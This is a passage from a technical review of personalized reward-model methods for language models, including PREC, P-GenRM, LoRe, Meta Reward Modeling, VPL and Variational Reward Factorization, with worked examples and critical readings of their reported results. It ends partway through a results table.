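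An important exception is that when labels were scarce, grouping had no clear advantage for the worst-off 30% of users, the people it was supposed to protect. With few labels, the pooled model gave them the best or nearly the best results, and it fell behind sharply only between 100 and 500 labels. The researchers attribute that fall to conflicting labels. The pooled model may have done well at first because a poorly trained one produces a robot that is tolerable to everybody, and more labels teach it to follow the majority.

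All 30 users had labels in the training data, so the experiments didn't test PREC on unseen users. PREC could place a new user by comparing their first few labels with the frozen decoders, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often this would choose the right group. Scripted users are also easier to model than people, because each applies one fixed rule to three features. The researchers name real preferences and physical robots as future work.

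The deployer must also set the number of groups. Kim and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a company may only be able to validate three policies. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), another method for learning from many users, estimates the number with a criterion that penalises extra groups. In one experiment, it found a majority and a minority early in a simulated robot's training but only one group later, because by then the robot had learned to satisfy both. The number of groups a method finds therefore depends on what users judge as well as on their preferences.

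### Earlier joint methods

Clustering users while learning a reward model for each cluster predates PREC, although Kim and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, it is new. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed an objective for choosing the group reward models and each annotator's group together. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) used EM to learn user groups and their reward models, although it then trained a single policy, aiming each step at the group the policy currently served worst. Kim and colleagues cite neither paper. By October 2025, Aouad and colleagues were using a hard-assignment version of this loop as a comparison method. PREC's new contributions are the fixed leak, the label-free encoder and the direct comparison with two-stage clustering.

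Another joint method, EM-DPO, learns user types and a policy for each type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes it to Chidambaram and colleagues. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) objects that EM lacks guarantees and that identifying the types requires additional assumptions. For example, 60% of anonymous labels favouring one answer could mean that 60% of people always prefer it or that everyone picks it 60% of the time. Several labels from the same person, which PREC has, help to distinguish these cases. But PREC's convergence proof doesn't resolve the objection, because a measure of fit can converge even when the groups found don't exist.

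### Linking users when the number of groups is unknown

In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (October 2025), Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues defend a more careful version of the two-stage approach. Their algorithm fits each user separately, calculates how unreliable each fit is, and links two users only when the data clearly support the link. It adapts a rule from *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (2025), which also treats the number of groups as unknown.

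Let $\hat\theta_u$ be user $u$'s fitted weights and $c_u$ a radius within which the true weights almost certainly lie. Users $u$ and $v$ are linked if

$$\|\hat\theta_u-\hat\theta_v\| < \hat\gamma-\alpha(c_u+c_v)$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is a threshold for how much linked users may differ, and $\alpha$, at least 1, makes the rule more cautious. With a threshold of 0.5 and $\alpha=1$, two users with radii of 0.1 are linked if their fitted weights are less than 0.3 apart. If one of them has a radius of 0.45 instead, the right-hand side is −0.05, so no link is possible.

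The radius depends on the direction in which the user's data are least informative. Ana's radius would be large no matter how many clips she labelled, because none of them differed in speed. The algorithm would leave her and Ben unlinked, which wastes data but avoids grouping either of them with the wrong people. Each user's final model then uses their own comparisons and those of everyone directly linked to them, so users have personal neighbourhoods more than shared groups. If Ana is linked to Carl and Carl to Dina, Ana's model uses Dina's data only if Ana and Dina are also linked.

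A wrong link adds comparisons from someone with different preferences. When everyone's comparisons cover all the features reasonably well, Liu and colleagues bound the reward a user loses, up to factors that don't depend on the links, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}+\hat\gamma\sqrt{\frac{n_w}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pooled comparisons and $n_w$ is the number that come from wrongly linked users. The first term is estimation variance, and the second is a form of prototype bias.

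With 1,000 correct comparisons, the expression is 0.032. Adding 100 comparisons from a wrongly linked user, with a threshold of 0.5, lowers the first term slightly but raises the total to 0.181. If everyone then gives ten times as many comparisons, the total is still 0.160. But for a user with only ten comparisons, the expression is 0.316, and adding 90 comparisons from people who differ by at most 0.2 lowers it to 0.290. A user with so little data can therefore benefit from being grouped with people who differ slightly.

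The linking rule doesn't allow this for new users. If a user has fewer comparisons than there are features, the data contain no information about at least one direction. With the constants the theory requires, that user's radius is then at least 7. The true weights of two users can never be more than 2 apart, so no sensible threshold would link that user to another. The experiments had 768 features and as few as 100 comparisons per user, so the algorithm must have run with settings outside the theory.

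Setting the threshold replaces choosing the number of groups. If the smallest difference between groups is known, it is the natural choice. Otherwise the threshold has to come from the data, and the paper gives both a strict and a loose way to estimate it. (In describing one experiment, it gets the effect of the threshold the wrong way round and says that very small values merge unrelated users.)

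The experiments compared the algorithm with k-means, a pooled model and individual models. With 40 simulated users in eight groups, and small differences inside each group, the algorithm's loss was 88.1% below that of k-means, 95.1% below that of the pooled model and only 3.39% below that of individual models. K-means therefore had about eight times the loss of not grouping users at all. On workers' choices between Reddit summaries, however, k-means did much better than individual models. The algorithm's loss there was 61.5% below that of k-means and 86.2% below that of individual models.

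For the Reddit figures, the researchers used a model fitted to the full dataset in place of a real worker's best policy, which is unknown. A low loss therefore shows only that a method came close to that model, which may not match the worker's preferences. The test users also had comparisons in the dataset, as in PREC's experiments.

### Asking for the missing comparisons

The paper's second algorithm asks the target user for extra comparisons where the pooled data are weakest. Let $M$ be a matrix that records how much information the data contain in each direction, and let $z$ be the difference between two answers' features. In each round, the algorithm chooses the pair with the largest value of

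$$\sqrt{z^{\top}M^{-1}z}$$

Suppose there are two features, with 100 units of information about length and 1 about formality. A pair that differs by one unit in length scores 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit in formality scores 1, so the system asks the user about formality. Twenty such questions raise the information about formality from 1 to 21. If half had been about length, it would have reached only 11. Liu and colleagues show that when information is this uneven across features, one chosen comparison can be worth as much as $d$ ordinary ones, where $d$ is the number of features. This assumes that the system can find pairs that differ in any chosen direction, which is hard with real text because a more formal answer is often longer too.

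In the tests, each method that used earlier data started with 20% of it and then asked 500 rounds of questions. On the Reddit data, the algorithm's loss was 57.5% lower than with randomly chosen questions and 87.6% lower than for a method that asked questions without any earlier data. On the simulated data, the reductions were 18.0% and 58.7%.

Five hundred questions are far too many for most new users. The algorithm also sets a user's links to other users before the first question and never changes them, so the answers can improve the user's weights but can't undo a wrong link. A user with no earlier comparisons starts with no links and gains nothing from anyone else's data.

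## P-GenRM: adding the judgements of similar users

*P-GenRM*, which Pinyi Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, works from only three comparisons per user. The language model writes a description of the user and a marking scheme before it scores an answer. It uses prototypes to narrow the search for similar earlier users, not to score answers. It then scores the same answers again using each similar user's preferences.

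### Writing a rubric before scoring

For each prediction, the model reads the new prompt, the candidate answers and three of the user's past comparisons. It writes down what the user seems to want and turns this into a rubric of criteria with percentage weights. It then marks each answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion and adds up the weighted marks. If the rubric gives 60% to depth and 40% to brevity, a long answer with 9 for depth and 4 for brevity scores 7.0, and a short one with 6 and 7 scores 6.4. The model therefore predicts that the user will choose the long answer.

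The model writes a new rubric for every prompt. When one person in the PRISM dataset asked for music recommendations, it gave helpfulness a weight of 30% and factual accuracy 20%. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, it raised accuracy to 25% and gave 15% to exploring several viewpoints. PAL can't adjust its weights in this way because they are fixed for each user.

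The model has no user-specific parameters. A new user's three comparisons go into the prompt, so the model needs no fitting for that user.

Training has three stages. The model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, which was given users' stated wishes as well as their past choices. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model is given only the past choices. It receives one point for scoring the user's chosen answer higher, and up to half a point more if another language model judges that its evaluation covers the user's stated wishes. The last stage gradually adds more of the hardest pairs and rewards only correct predictions.

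Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy after each training stage on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors talk to two anonymous language models and pick the better answer. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 56.4% for the untrained model to 66.8%, 71.1% and 72.7% after the three stages. On PRISM, it rose from 52.0% to 57.1%, 63.8% and 65.3%. Training therefore added 13 to 16 points before the model used any judgements from similar users.

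### From descriptions to similar users

A small model embeds the written descriptions, and K-means sorts the embeddings into 50 clusters, whose centres are the initial prototypes. P-GenRM writes a separate description for each user and situation, so the same person can belong to one cluster when asking about music and another when asking about ethics.

Two similar descriptions may come from people who choose differently, so the next step adjusts each prototype to fit the choices of the users in its cluster. Let $a$ be a prototype, $q$ the embedding of a prompt, and $v$ a summary of three past choices by a user in the cluster, with more weight on choices relevant to the prompt and the prototype. The method combines them as

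$$z = a+\lambda_1W_1q+\lambda_2W_2v$$

where the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each part counts. An answer with embedding $y$ gets the score $z\cdot y$. The loss for a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(z\cdot y^+-z\cdot y^-\big)+\lambda_3\|a-\mu\|^2+\lambda_4\|a-a_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two terms keep the prototype near the centre $\mu$ of its cluster and near its previous position $a_{\text{old}}$.

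This example of how one choice moves a prototype leaves out the prompt, the history and the two penalties, so that $z=a$. Suppose the prototype is at (0.6, 0.2), the chosen answer at (0.2, 0.9) and the rejected one at (0.9, 0.2). The answers score 0.30 and 0.58, respectively, so the chosen answer has a probability of only 43%. A gradient step of size 0.5 moves the prototype to about (0.4, 0.4), where both answers score 0.44 and the probability is 50%. More such choices would move it further. Afterwards, each description is assigned to the nearest prototype.

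For a new user, the system runs the last part of this process. The model describes the user from three comparisons, and the system embeds the description, finds the nearest prototype, and picks the users in that cluster whose descriptions are most similar. A misleading description can therefore distort both the model's own judgement and the choice of similar users. If the user chose the more accurate answer in all three comparisons and it happened to be the longer one each time, the model may describe the user as preferring long answers, and the search will return other users who prefer them.

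Because the similar users are real people with their own past choices, the method is closer to the correlation method for film ratings than to hard assignment. Prototype bias now depends on how much the selected neighbours differ from the new user. The paper doesn't test the method without adjusting the prototypes, or with a search for neighbours among all users at once, so it is unclear how much the adjustment or the clustering contributes.

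### Two averages with equal weight

The model scores each answer $m$ times for the user, writing a new description and rubric each time, and once for each of $n$ similar users. The final score is the sum of the two averages:

$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m}s_x^{\text{own}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}s_w^{\text{similar}}$$

Suppose the long and short answers from before keep the same marks for depth and brevity under every rubric. The user's first rubric gives depth a weight of 60%, and a second attempt gives it 50%. The rubrics of two similar users give it 60% and 20%.

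| Rubric | Weight on depth | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User, first attempt | 60% | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| User, second attempt | 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| First similar user | 60% | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Second similar user | 20% | 5.0 | 6.8 |

The user's own averages are 6.75 for the long answer and 6.45 for the short one. The similar users' averages are 6.00 and 6.60. Adding these gives 12.75 for the long answer and 13.05 for the short one, so the model predicts that the user will choose the short answer, although the user's own rubrics favour the long one. Larger leads also count for more, so the second similar user's 1.8-point lead for the short answer outweighs the 0.6-point leads for the long answer from two other rubrics.

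The long answer would win if the user's own average counted more than twice as much as the other, but P-GenRM's formula gives each average a weight of 50%, however much the user has said. In the earlier example of a shopper's partworth, hierarchical Bayes gave the shopper's own data a weight of 20% when those data were unreliable and 80% after more ratings.

A long history would not make the user's own scores much more reliable either, because the system draws only three past comparisons at random. Writing 16 rubrics instead of one averages out the randomness in the model's output but adds no information about the user, so the estimation variance from using only three comparisons remains.

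### What similar users add

The Chatbot Arena and PRISM data come from PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark that Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over five runs.

| Own scores | Similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 65.3 ± 0.6 |
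| 8 | 0 | 73.6 ± 1.5 | 65.8 ± 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 73.7 ± 1.4 | 66.2 ± 0.8 |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9 ± 1.7 | 66.7 ± 0.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 74.3 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 74.9 ± 1.8 | 67.4 ± 0.8 |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6 ± 1.6 | 67.7 ± 0.7 |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9 ± 1.7 | 68.1 ± 0.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 64.6 ± 0.7 |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9 ± 1.5 | 57.7 ± 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the gain of about three points from replacing a single score with 16 scores for the user plus those of eight similar users. Adding the similar users contributes 2.1 of these points on Chatbot Arena and 1.4 on PRISM. But 32 scores for the user, without any similar users, trail the best result by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, so most of the improvement comes from scoring the answers more often.

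Adding scores from similar users seems to be a slightly better use of the computing budget than adding more of the user's own. Eight own scores plus scores from eight similar users beat 16 own scores by 1.0 point on Chatbot Arena and 0.8 on PRISM. With eight scores in total, an even split also did better, though by less than half a point. Each difference is smaller than its standard error. All of them favour including similar users, but they come from the same test data, so they aren't independent confirmations.

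The best evidence that similar users help comes from PRISM, where adding the judgements of four similar users to eight of the user's own scores raised accuracy by 1.75 points. This gain is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is 0.9 if the runs are independent. On Chatbot Arena, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

The size of the test set matters too. Ryan and colleagues give 95% intervals of about ±5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.7 on PRISM for their fine-tuned reward models. A test set of about 300 comparisons would give an interval of ±5.3 points, and on a set that size, 0.3 points is a single comparison. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when two methods are tested on the same comparisons, but a difference of one comparison is still very weak evidence.

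The judgements of similar users predicted a user's preferences poorly on their own. Using eight similar users and none of the user's own scores gave accuracy 5.8 points lower on Chatbot Arena, and 7.7 points lower on PRISM, than using a single score of the user's own. On PRISM, accuracy was also well below the pooled model's 63.3%. Either the similar users had rather different preferences from the user, or three comparisons were too few to find the right users.

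Using 16 similar users instead of eight reduced accuracy by more than three points on both datasets, to below what 16 own scores achieved alone. Similar users still made up half of the total score, so their influence hadn't grown, and the extra eight must have been much worse matches. On Chatbot Arena, small clusters could explain this. The benchmark has 1,338 comparisons from 131 users, so if each comparison produced one description, the average cluster would contain 27 descriptions, some of them from the same person. Finding 16 different users would mean taking in most of the cluster. But the PRISM clusters are several times larger, and accuracy fell just as far there.

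The extra scoring adds fairly little time. A run through the Chatbot Arena test set on eight GPUs took 14 minutes with a single score, and 23 minutes with 16 scores for the user plus scores for eight similar users. The model processes the user's history once for all 16 scores and can score for the similar users in parallel. It still has to write out an evaluation each time, which is slower than producing a number directly.

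Zhang and colleagues also used P-GenRM as the reward for training Llama 3.1 8B to write answers. Three language models, not the users themselves, rated how well the answers suited each user on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.95 to 3.35, above the 3.16 of the 70-billion-parameter version without this training. Zhang and colleagues mention only each user's own history when describing the training, so the result is evidence for the written rubrics more than for the prototypes.

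### Choosing 50 prototypes

The researchers chose the number of prototypes by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the embedded descriptions. PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They chose 50 because further directions added little information, and because they expected scoring with more prototypes to require much more computation. The second reason is puzzling, since the number of scores per answer depends on $m$ and $n$, and placing a user among more prototypes takes only a few more distance calculations.

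The number of directions in which people vary can also differ from the number of prototypes needed to describe them well. People spread evenly along a line vary in one direction but may need many prototypes, and three tight clusters in a plane vary in two directions but need three prototypes. PCA can therefore suggest a starting number of prototypes, but an experiment is needed to choose the final number.

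The paper reports one, with eight own scores and four similar users:

| Prototypes | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 25 | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 73.7% | 67.3% |
| 125 | 73.5% | 67.2% |

The first row shows results for a single score with no similar users, so the change from 0 to 25 prototypes also includes the benefit of scoring more often. A fairer baseline is eight scores for the user alone, which gave 73.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM. Compared with that, results with 25 prototypes were 0.4 points worse on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 points better on PRISM, while results with 50 were 0.7 and 1.75 points better. With 125, the Chatbot Arena result was again slightly below the baseline.

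Fifty prototypes scored highest on both datasets, but the lead over 100 was only 0.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.3 on PRISM, well within the standard errors. The results are consistent with almost any number from 50 to 125. The comparison doesn't include a single prototype, which would mean picking similar users from the whole population and would show whether dividing people into clusters helps at all.

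On PRISM, the clusters ranged from 18 to 930 samples, with a median of 105. The average accuracy over clusters, each counted equally, was 65.2%, almost the same as the 65.3% over all samples. This suggests that the model did not mainly learn the preferences of the big clusters, since accuracy should then have been lower on the small ones.

Accuracy in individual clusters ranged from 58.1% to 75.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone could explain this spread, since the measured accuracy in a cluster of 105 samples would have a standard error of about 4.7 points if the true accuracy were 65%. So there is no sign that the model is less accurate for some clusters than for others. However, the overall accuracy of 65.3% is for P-GenRM without extra scoring, so this comparison doesn't show whether adding similar users helps members of small clusters, who have fewer neighbours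 to choose from, as much as everyone else.

### Users with almost no history

The *P-GenRM* researchers claim in their conference slides that the extra scoring "alleviates the cold-start problem". If so, it should help most when a user has given only one or two comparisons. They varied the number of comparisons on Chatbot Arena, but only for the version of the model that doesn't use similar users' judgements.

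| Comparisons per user | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59.8 ± 2.7% |
| 2 | 64.6 ± 2.1% |
| 3 | 72.7 ± 1.9% |
| 4 | 72.5 ± 1.6% |

With one or two comparisons from a user, the model did worse than a pooled model, which scored 67.2% without any comparisons from that user. A service using P-GenRM would therefore do better to start a new user on a pooled model and switch to P-GenRM at the third comparison. It is unknown whether adding the judgements of similar users would let P-GenRM match the pooled model before then.

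The levelling off after three comparisons is also surprising. The paper attributes it to three choices being the fewest that can reveal a consistent pattern. But Ryan and colleagues found that their method, which also writes a description of each user, gained about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena for each extra comparison, up to 15. P-GenRM may be leaving useful information unused by stopping at three.

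It is also unclear whether the main results are for seen or unseen users. Ryan and colleagues kept half of the benchmark's users for testing, 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. Zhang and colleagues describe the full set of users but don't say how they divided it or whether they used the test users' descriptions to form the prototypes.

Their explicit cold-start test used *LaMP-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions from the StackExchange websites that the model had not seen in training. A user's profile consists of their earlier questions. The marking criteria come from the user's longer explanation of what they wanted to know, which the answering system doesn't see. P-GenRM learned to describe people from their choices between answers, but these profiles contain no such choices.

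LaMP-QA has no ready-made answers to rank, so the researchers had six language models answer every question. Three language-model judges, which did have the criteria, scored the answers, and the total scores gave a reference ranking of the six models. Each reward model then scored the same answers using three items from each user's history, which gave a second ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings in each of the benchmark's three subject areas using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

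| Reward model | Arts | Personal life | Society | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P-GenRM (8 billion parameters), 8 own scores and 4 similar users | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.619 |

P-GenRM had the highest average of the seven models tested, and Qwen3, with about 30 times as many parameters, came second. To see how small the difference is, let $d_i$ be the difference between system $i$'s positions in the two rankings. For six systems without ties, the correlation is

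$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 1-\frac{\sum d_i^2}{35}$$

The sum of squared differences is always even, so the smallest possible step is 2/35, or 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3 in two subject areas and one step behind in the third. Over all three areas, the squared differences total 38 for P-GenRM and 40 for Qwen3. Swapping two neighbouring systems in one ranking could produce that gap.

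Even P-GenRM's best figure, 0.714, is weak evidence by itself, because a random ranking of six systems would score at least that high about 7% of the time. The three areas contain 767, 989 and 1,074 questions, according to *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025), but the researchers reduced each area to a single ranking of six systems.

A more basic problem is that the test doesn't require personalisation. It adds up scores over all the users in an area, so it measures which systems give better answers overall. A pooled model with no information about individual users could score a perfect 1 by correctly judging the average quality of the six systems. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both judges and ranked systems, so any bias towards their own answers would have affected the reference ranking. There is also no result for P-GenRM without similar users, so even a clear win would not have been evidence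 for the prototypes.

Choosing the best answer to each question separately is a more direct test, and a much harder one for general-purpose reward models. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a language model wrote 64 candidate answers to each prompt. In all three LaMP-QA areas, the strongest general reward model picked answers that were no closer to the reference texts than a single answer generated without any selection, although some of the 64 candidates were much closer.

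## Methods that share structure without forming groups

P-GenRM clusters users only to shorten its search for similar users. Several rival methods learn from many users without clustering them. Each has a large part shared by all users and a small part for each individual, which may be a list of weights, a hidden vector, a set of neighbours or a written summary.

### Weighted sums of base rewards

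Designers of film recommenders often picture people's ratings as a huge table, mostly empty, with a row for each user and a column for each film. If tastes vary in only a few ways, a few numbers per user and per film are enough to fill in the gaps. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this idea to language models. A table with a column for every possible answer would be impossibly large, so LoRe learns $B$ base functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_B$ that can score any answer. User $i$'s reward is

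$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

In LoRe's experiments, a frozen reward model turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and each base function is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training fits the base functions and the seen users' weights together. For an unseen user, LoRe fits only the user's weights, as PAL does. The loss is convex in those weights, so this step can't get stuck in a poor local solution, as EM can.

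LoRe's base functions are much like prototypes. Each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so their reward is a convex mixture of the base functions, and a user with all the weight on one base function has exactly that function as their reward. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula, and LoRe shares PAL's convex-hull limit.

### What unrestricted weights can represent

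Suppose the first base function scores an answer by its length in hundreds of words, and the second adds points for formality to the same length score. A user who cares only about formality compares a formal 200-word answer, which gets two points for formality, with a casual 500-word answer, which gets none.

| Weights on the two base functions | Formal answer | Casual answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 5 |
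| 0 and 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| −1 and 2 | 6 | 5 |
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both base functions score the casual answer at least one point higher than the formal one, so every convex mixture of them does too. Any such mixture gives the casual answer at least a 73% chance of being picked, while this user picks the formal answer 88% of the time.

Weights that include a negative number but still sum to one, such as −1 and 2, rank this pair correctly but don't capture the user's preferences. Both base functions add a point for each extra hundred words, so the combined score does too, and a casual answer of 900 words would beat the formal one by 9 to 6. Length drops out of the score only when the weights sum to zero, as −1 and 1 do.

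If the weights must be non-negative but need not sum to 1, they can also reflect how consistently a user chooses. Weights of 0 and 3 rank answers exactly as 0 and 1 do, but they triple the differences in score between answers, which suits a user who chooses very consistently. Weights near zero suit someone who chooses almost at random. Non-negative weights of any size cannot reverse a ranking on which all the base functions agree.

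Unrestricted weights are risky with only five comparisons. Some set of weights usually explains all five choices, and doubling those weights makes the choices more probable still. The best fit therefore has infinitely large weights and predicts the choices with complete certainty. A method with unrestricted weights has to prevent this, either by penalizing large weights, as PReF does, or by stopping the fit early. Convex weights can't grow without limit because they are nonnegative and sum to one.

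### How LoRe did on new users

One of LoRe's tests used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score the same answers. Each simulated user's preferences were a weighted average of the ten models' scores. With the most varied set of users and nine comparisons from each unseen user, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of the unseen users' choices, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model and 86.5% for both PAL and VPL. However, the users were simulated in a way that matches LoRe's assumption about how preferences are structured.

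In the test on PRISM, which has real users, the unseen users had given fewer than four comparisons each on average. LoRe scored 71.0%, ten points above the pooled model, while PAL and VPL both scored below the pooled model. LoRe's gain, which was large for so little data, disappeared when two other teams reran the method.

### Learning where to start

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) made the first of these reruns in *One Adapts to Any*, as a comparison for their own method, Meta Reward Modeling. It uses the same weighted sum, with no stated restriction on the weights. LoRe trains its base functions to work once each seen user's weights fit well, whereas Meta Reward Modeling trains its base functions and shared starting weights to work after one small update, which is all a new user will get.

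Each training step takes two seen users and splits each one's comparisons, using 10% to adapt the weights and 90% to test the result. From the starting weights $w_0$, the method takes one gradient step on user $i$'s smaller part:

$$w_i = w_0-\alpha\nabla L_i(w_0)$$

It then measures the loss of $w_i$ on the larger part and changes both $w_0$ and the base functions to reduce that loss. For a new user, it takes only the gradient step.

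Suppose the starting weights are 1 and 0.5, and a new user picks an answer that scores 1 lower than the other answer on the first base function and 2 higher on the second. Its weighted lead is zero, so the model gave that choice a 50% probability. A step with $\alpha=0.5$ moves the weights to 0.75 and 1, which raises the lead to 1.25 and the probability to 78%.

The method also gives more influence to users it fits badly. It multiplies each user's test loss $L_i$ by

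$$\sigma\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch. If the two users have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.60.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM users and 40 of the Reddit workers, with half of each set unseen. Each unseen Reddit worker supplied 50 comparisons for adaptation, and each seen worker supplied 100 or 150 for training. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen users, averaged over 20 random splits.

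| Model | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per seen worker | Reddit, 150 per seen worker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same embeddings | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

LoRe scored eight points lower on PRISM than its own paper reported, and one point lower than the pooled model. The eight-point gap is hard to explain because the set-up closely followed the original, including the frozen embeddings and the rule for excluding users with few conversations. The team that ran this test had a rival method, and so less reason to tune LoRe carefully, but LoRe's original figure now looks doubtful.

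The last row of the table isn't a fair comparison, because most of the other methods used the older embeddings. With the older embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 and 1.3 on Reddit. On Reddit, its lead over LoRe was less than a point.

Even these small gains may not come mainly from personalisation. The method adapts to a new user in a single step, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on Reddit. With Adam, the optimiser Cai and colleagues used, a first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, so it has little effect unless the base scores are very large. Accuracy was also only slightly lower with one base function than with two, and more than two didn't help. With only one, a positive weight rescales the scores without changing which answer ranks higher. But accuracy on unseen users rose as they supplied more comparisons,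 so adaptation must have some effect. The ablations don't include the starting weights without adaptation, which would show how large that effect is.

The emphasis on hard users had a small effect too. Among unseen PRISM users, average accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth was 37.9% with it and 37.2% without it. Luck could explain most of why both figures are worse than guessing. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. Luck is a minor factor for the Reddit workers, who each had well over a thousand test comparisons. Meta Reward Modeling also did best for the worst-predicted tenth of these workers, although that is only four people out of 40.

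### Inferring a vector from the comparisons

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. An encoder network reads a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector. The reward model takes that vector as an input along with the answer. In the version that Bose and colleagues ran, the vector had 512 numbers. Random noise in the vector during training pushes the reward model to give sensible scores across the whole space of vectors, including regions with no training users. For a new user, VPL fits no weights and needs only one pass of their comparisons through the encoder.

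The reward can depend on the vector in any way the network can learn, so VPL does not confine an unusual user to a convex hull. But nothing forces the reward model to use the vector, and when each user supplies little data, training can produce a model that ignores it, a failure called posterior collapse.

Results in *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) suggest that VPL's user vector had little influence on its predictions. They simulated two groups of users, one that put helpfulness first and one that put honesty first, with eight comparisons from each user. On pairs where the two groups disagreed, VPL was right 50.3% of the time and the pooled model 49.9%. Bose and colleagues found that extra comparisons from a new user barely improved VPL's predictions, as one would also expect if the vector had little influence.

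### Carrying uncertainty into the weights

Variational Reward Factorization combines an encoder like VPL's with base functions like LoRe's. Lee, Kweon and colleagues developed it because existing methods represent each user by a single set of weights, without recording how reliable those weights are (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026).

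The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution over the user's position in a shared space. The method then combines these distributions, giving more weight to the more certain ones. Suppose the space has one dimension. One comparison gives a mean of 1 with a variance of 0.25, and another gives a mean of 3 with a variance of 1. Their precisions (one divided by the variance) are 4 and 1, so the combined mean is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3)/5 = 1.4 and the combined variance is 1/5 = 0.2.

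Each base function also has a normal distribution in this space. The user's weight on a base function falls with the distance

$$d_k^2=\frac{1}{D}\Big(\|\mu_u-\mu_k\|^2+\|\sigma_u-\sigma_k\|^2\Big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the user $u$ and the base $k$, and $D$ is the number of dimensions. A softmax turns the distances into mixture weights. If the user above has two bases to choose from, equally wide and centred at 1 and 3, the weights are 0.92 and 0.08 at a softmax temperature of 1. The bases are therefore soft prototypes, and a new user gets their weights without any fitting.

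The method captures uncertainty less fully than its name suggests. The combined variance depends only on the precisions, so two comparisons that indicate opposite tastes give the same variance as two that agree. The user's variance also affects the weights only when the bases differ in width, in which case a higher variance shifts weight towards the wider bases. If all the bases are equally wide, it adds the same amount to every distance and the weights don't change.

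A second adjustment affects how confident each prediction is. Let $m$ be the weighted average of the base functions' leads for one answer over another, and $s^2$ their weighted variance. The model uses

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

If the weights are equal and the two leads are 4 and 0, then $m$ is 2 and $s^2$ is 4, and the probability drops from 88% to 78%. The predicted winner never changes, so the formula can affect accuracy only through training. It also treats mixture weights as probabilities of membership, but for someone who really lies halfway between the two bases, 88% would be correct.

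Lee and colleagues compared the methods using a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the most varied version of PersonalLLM, on Reddit with 150 training comparisons per seen worker, and on PRISM.

| Model | PersonalLLM, seen | PersonalLLM, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled | 90.3 | 90.5 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
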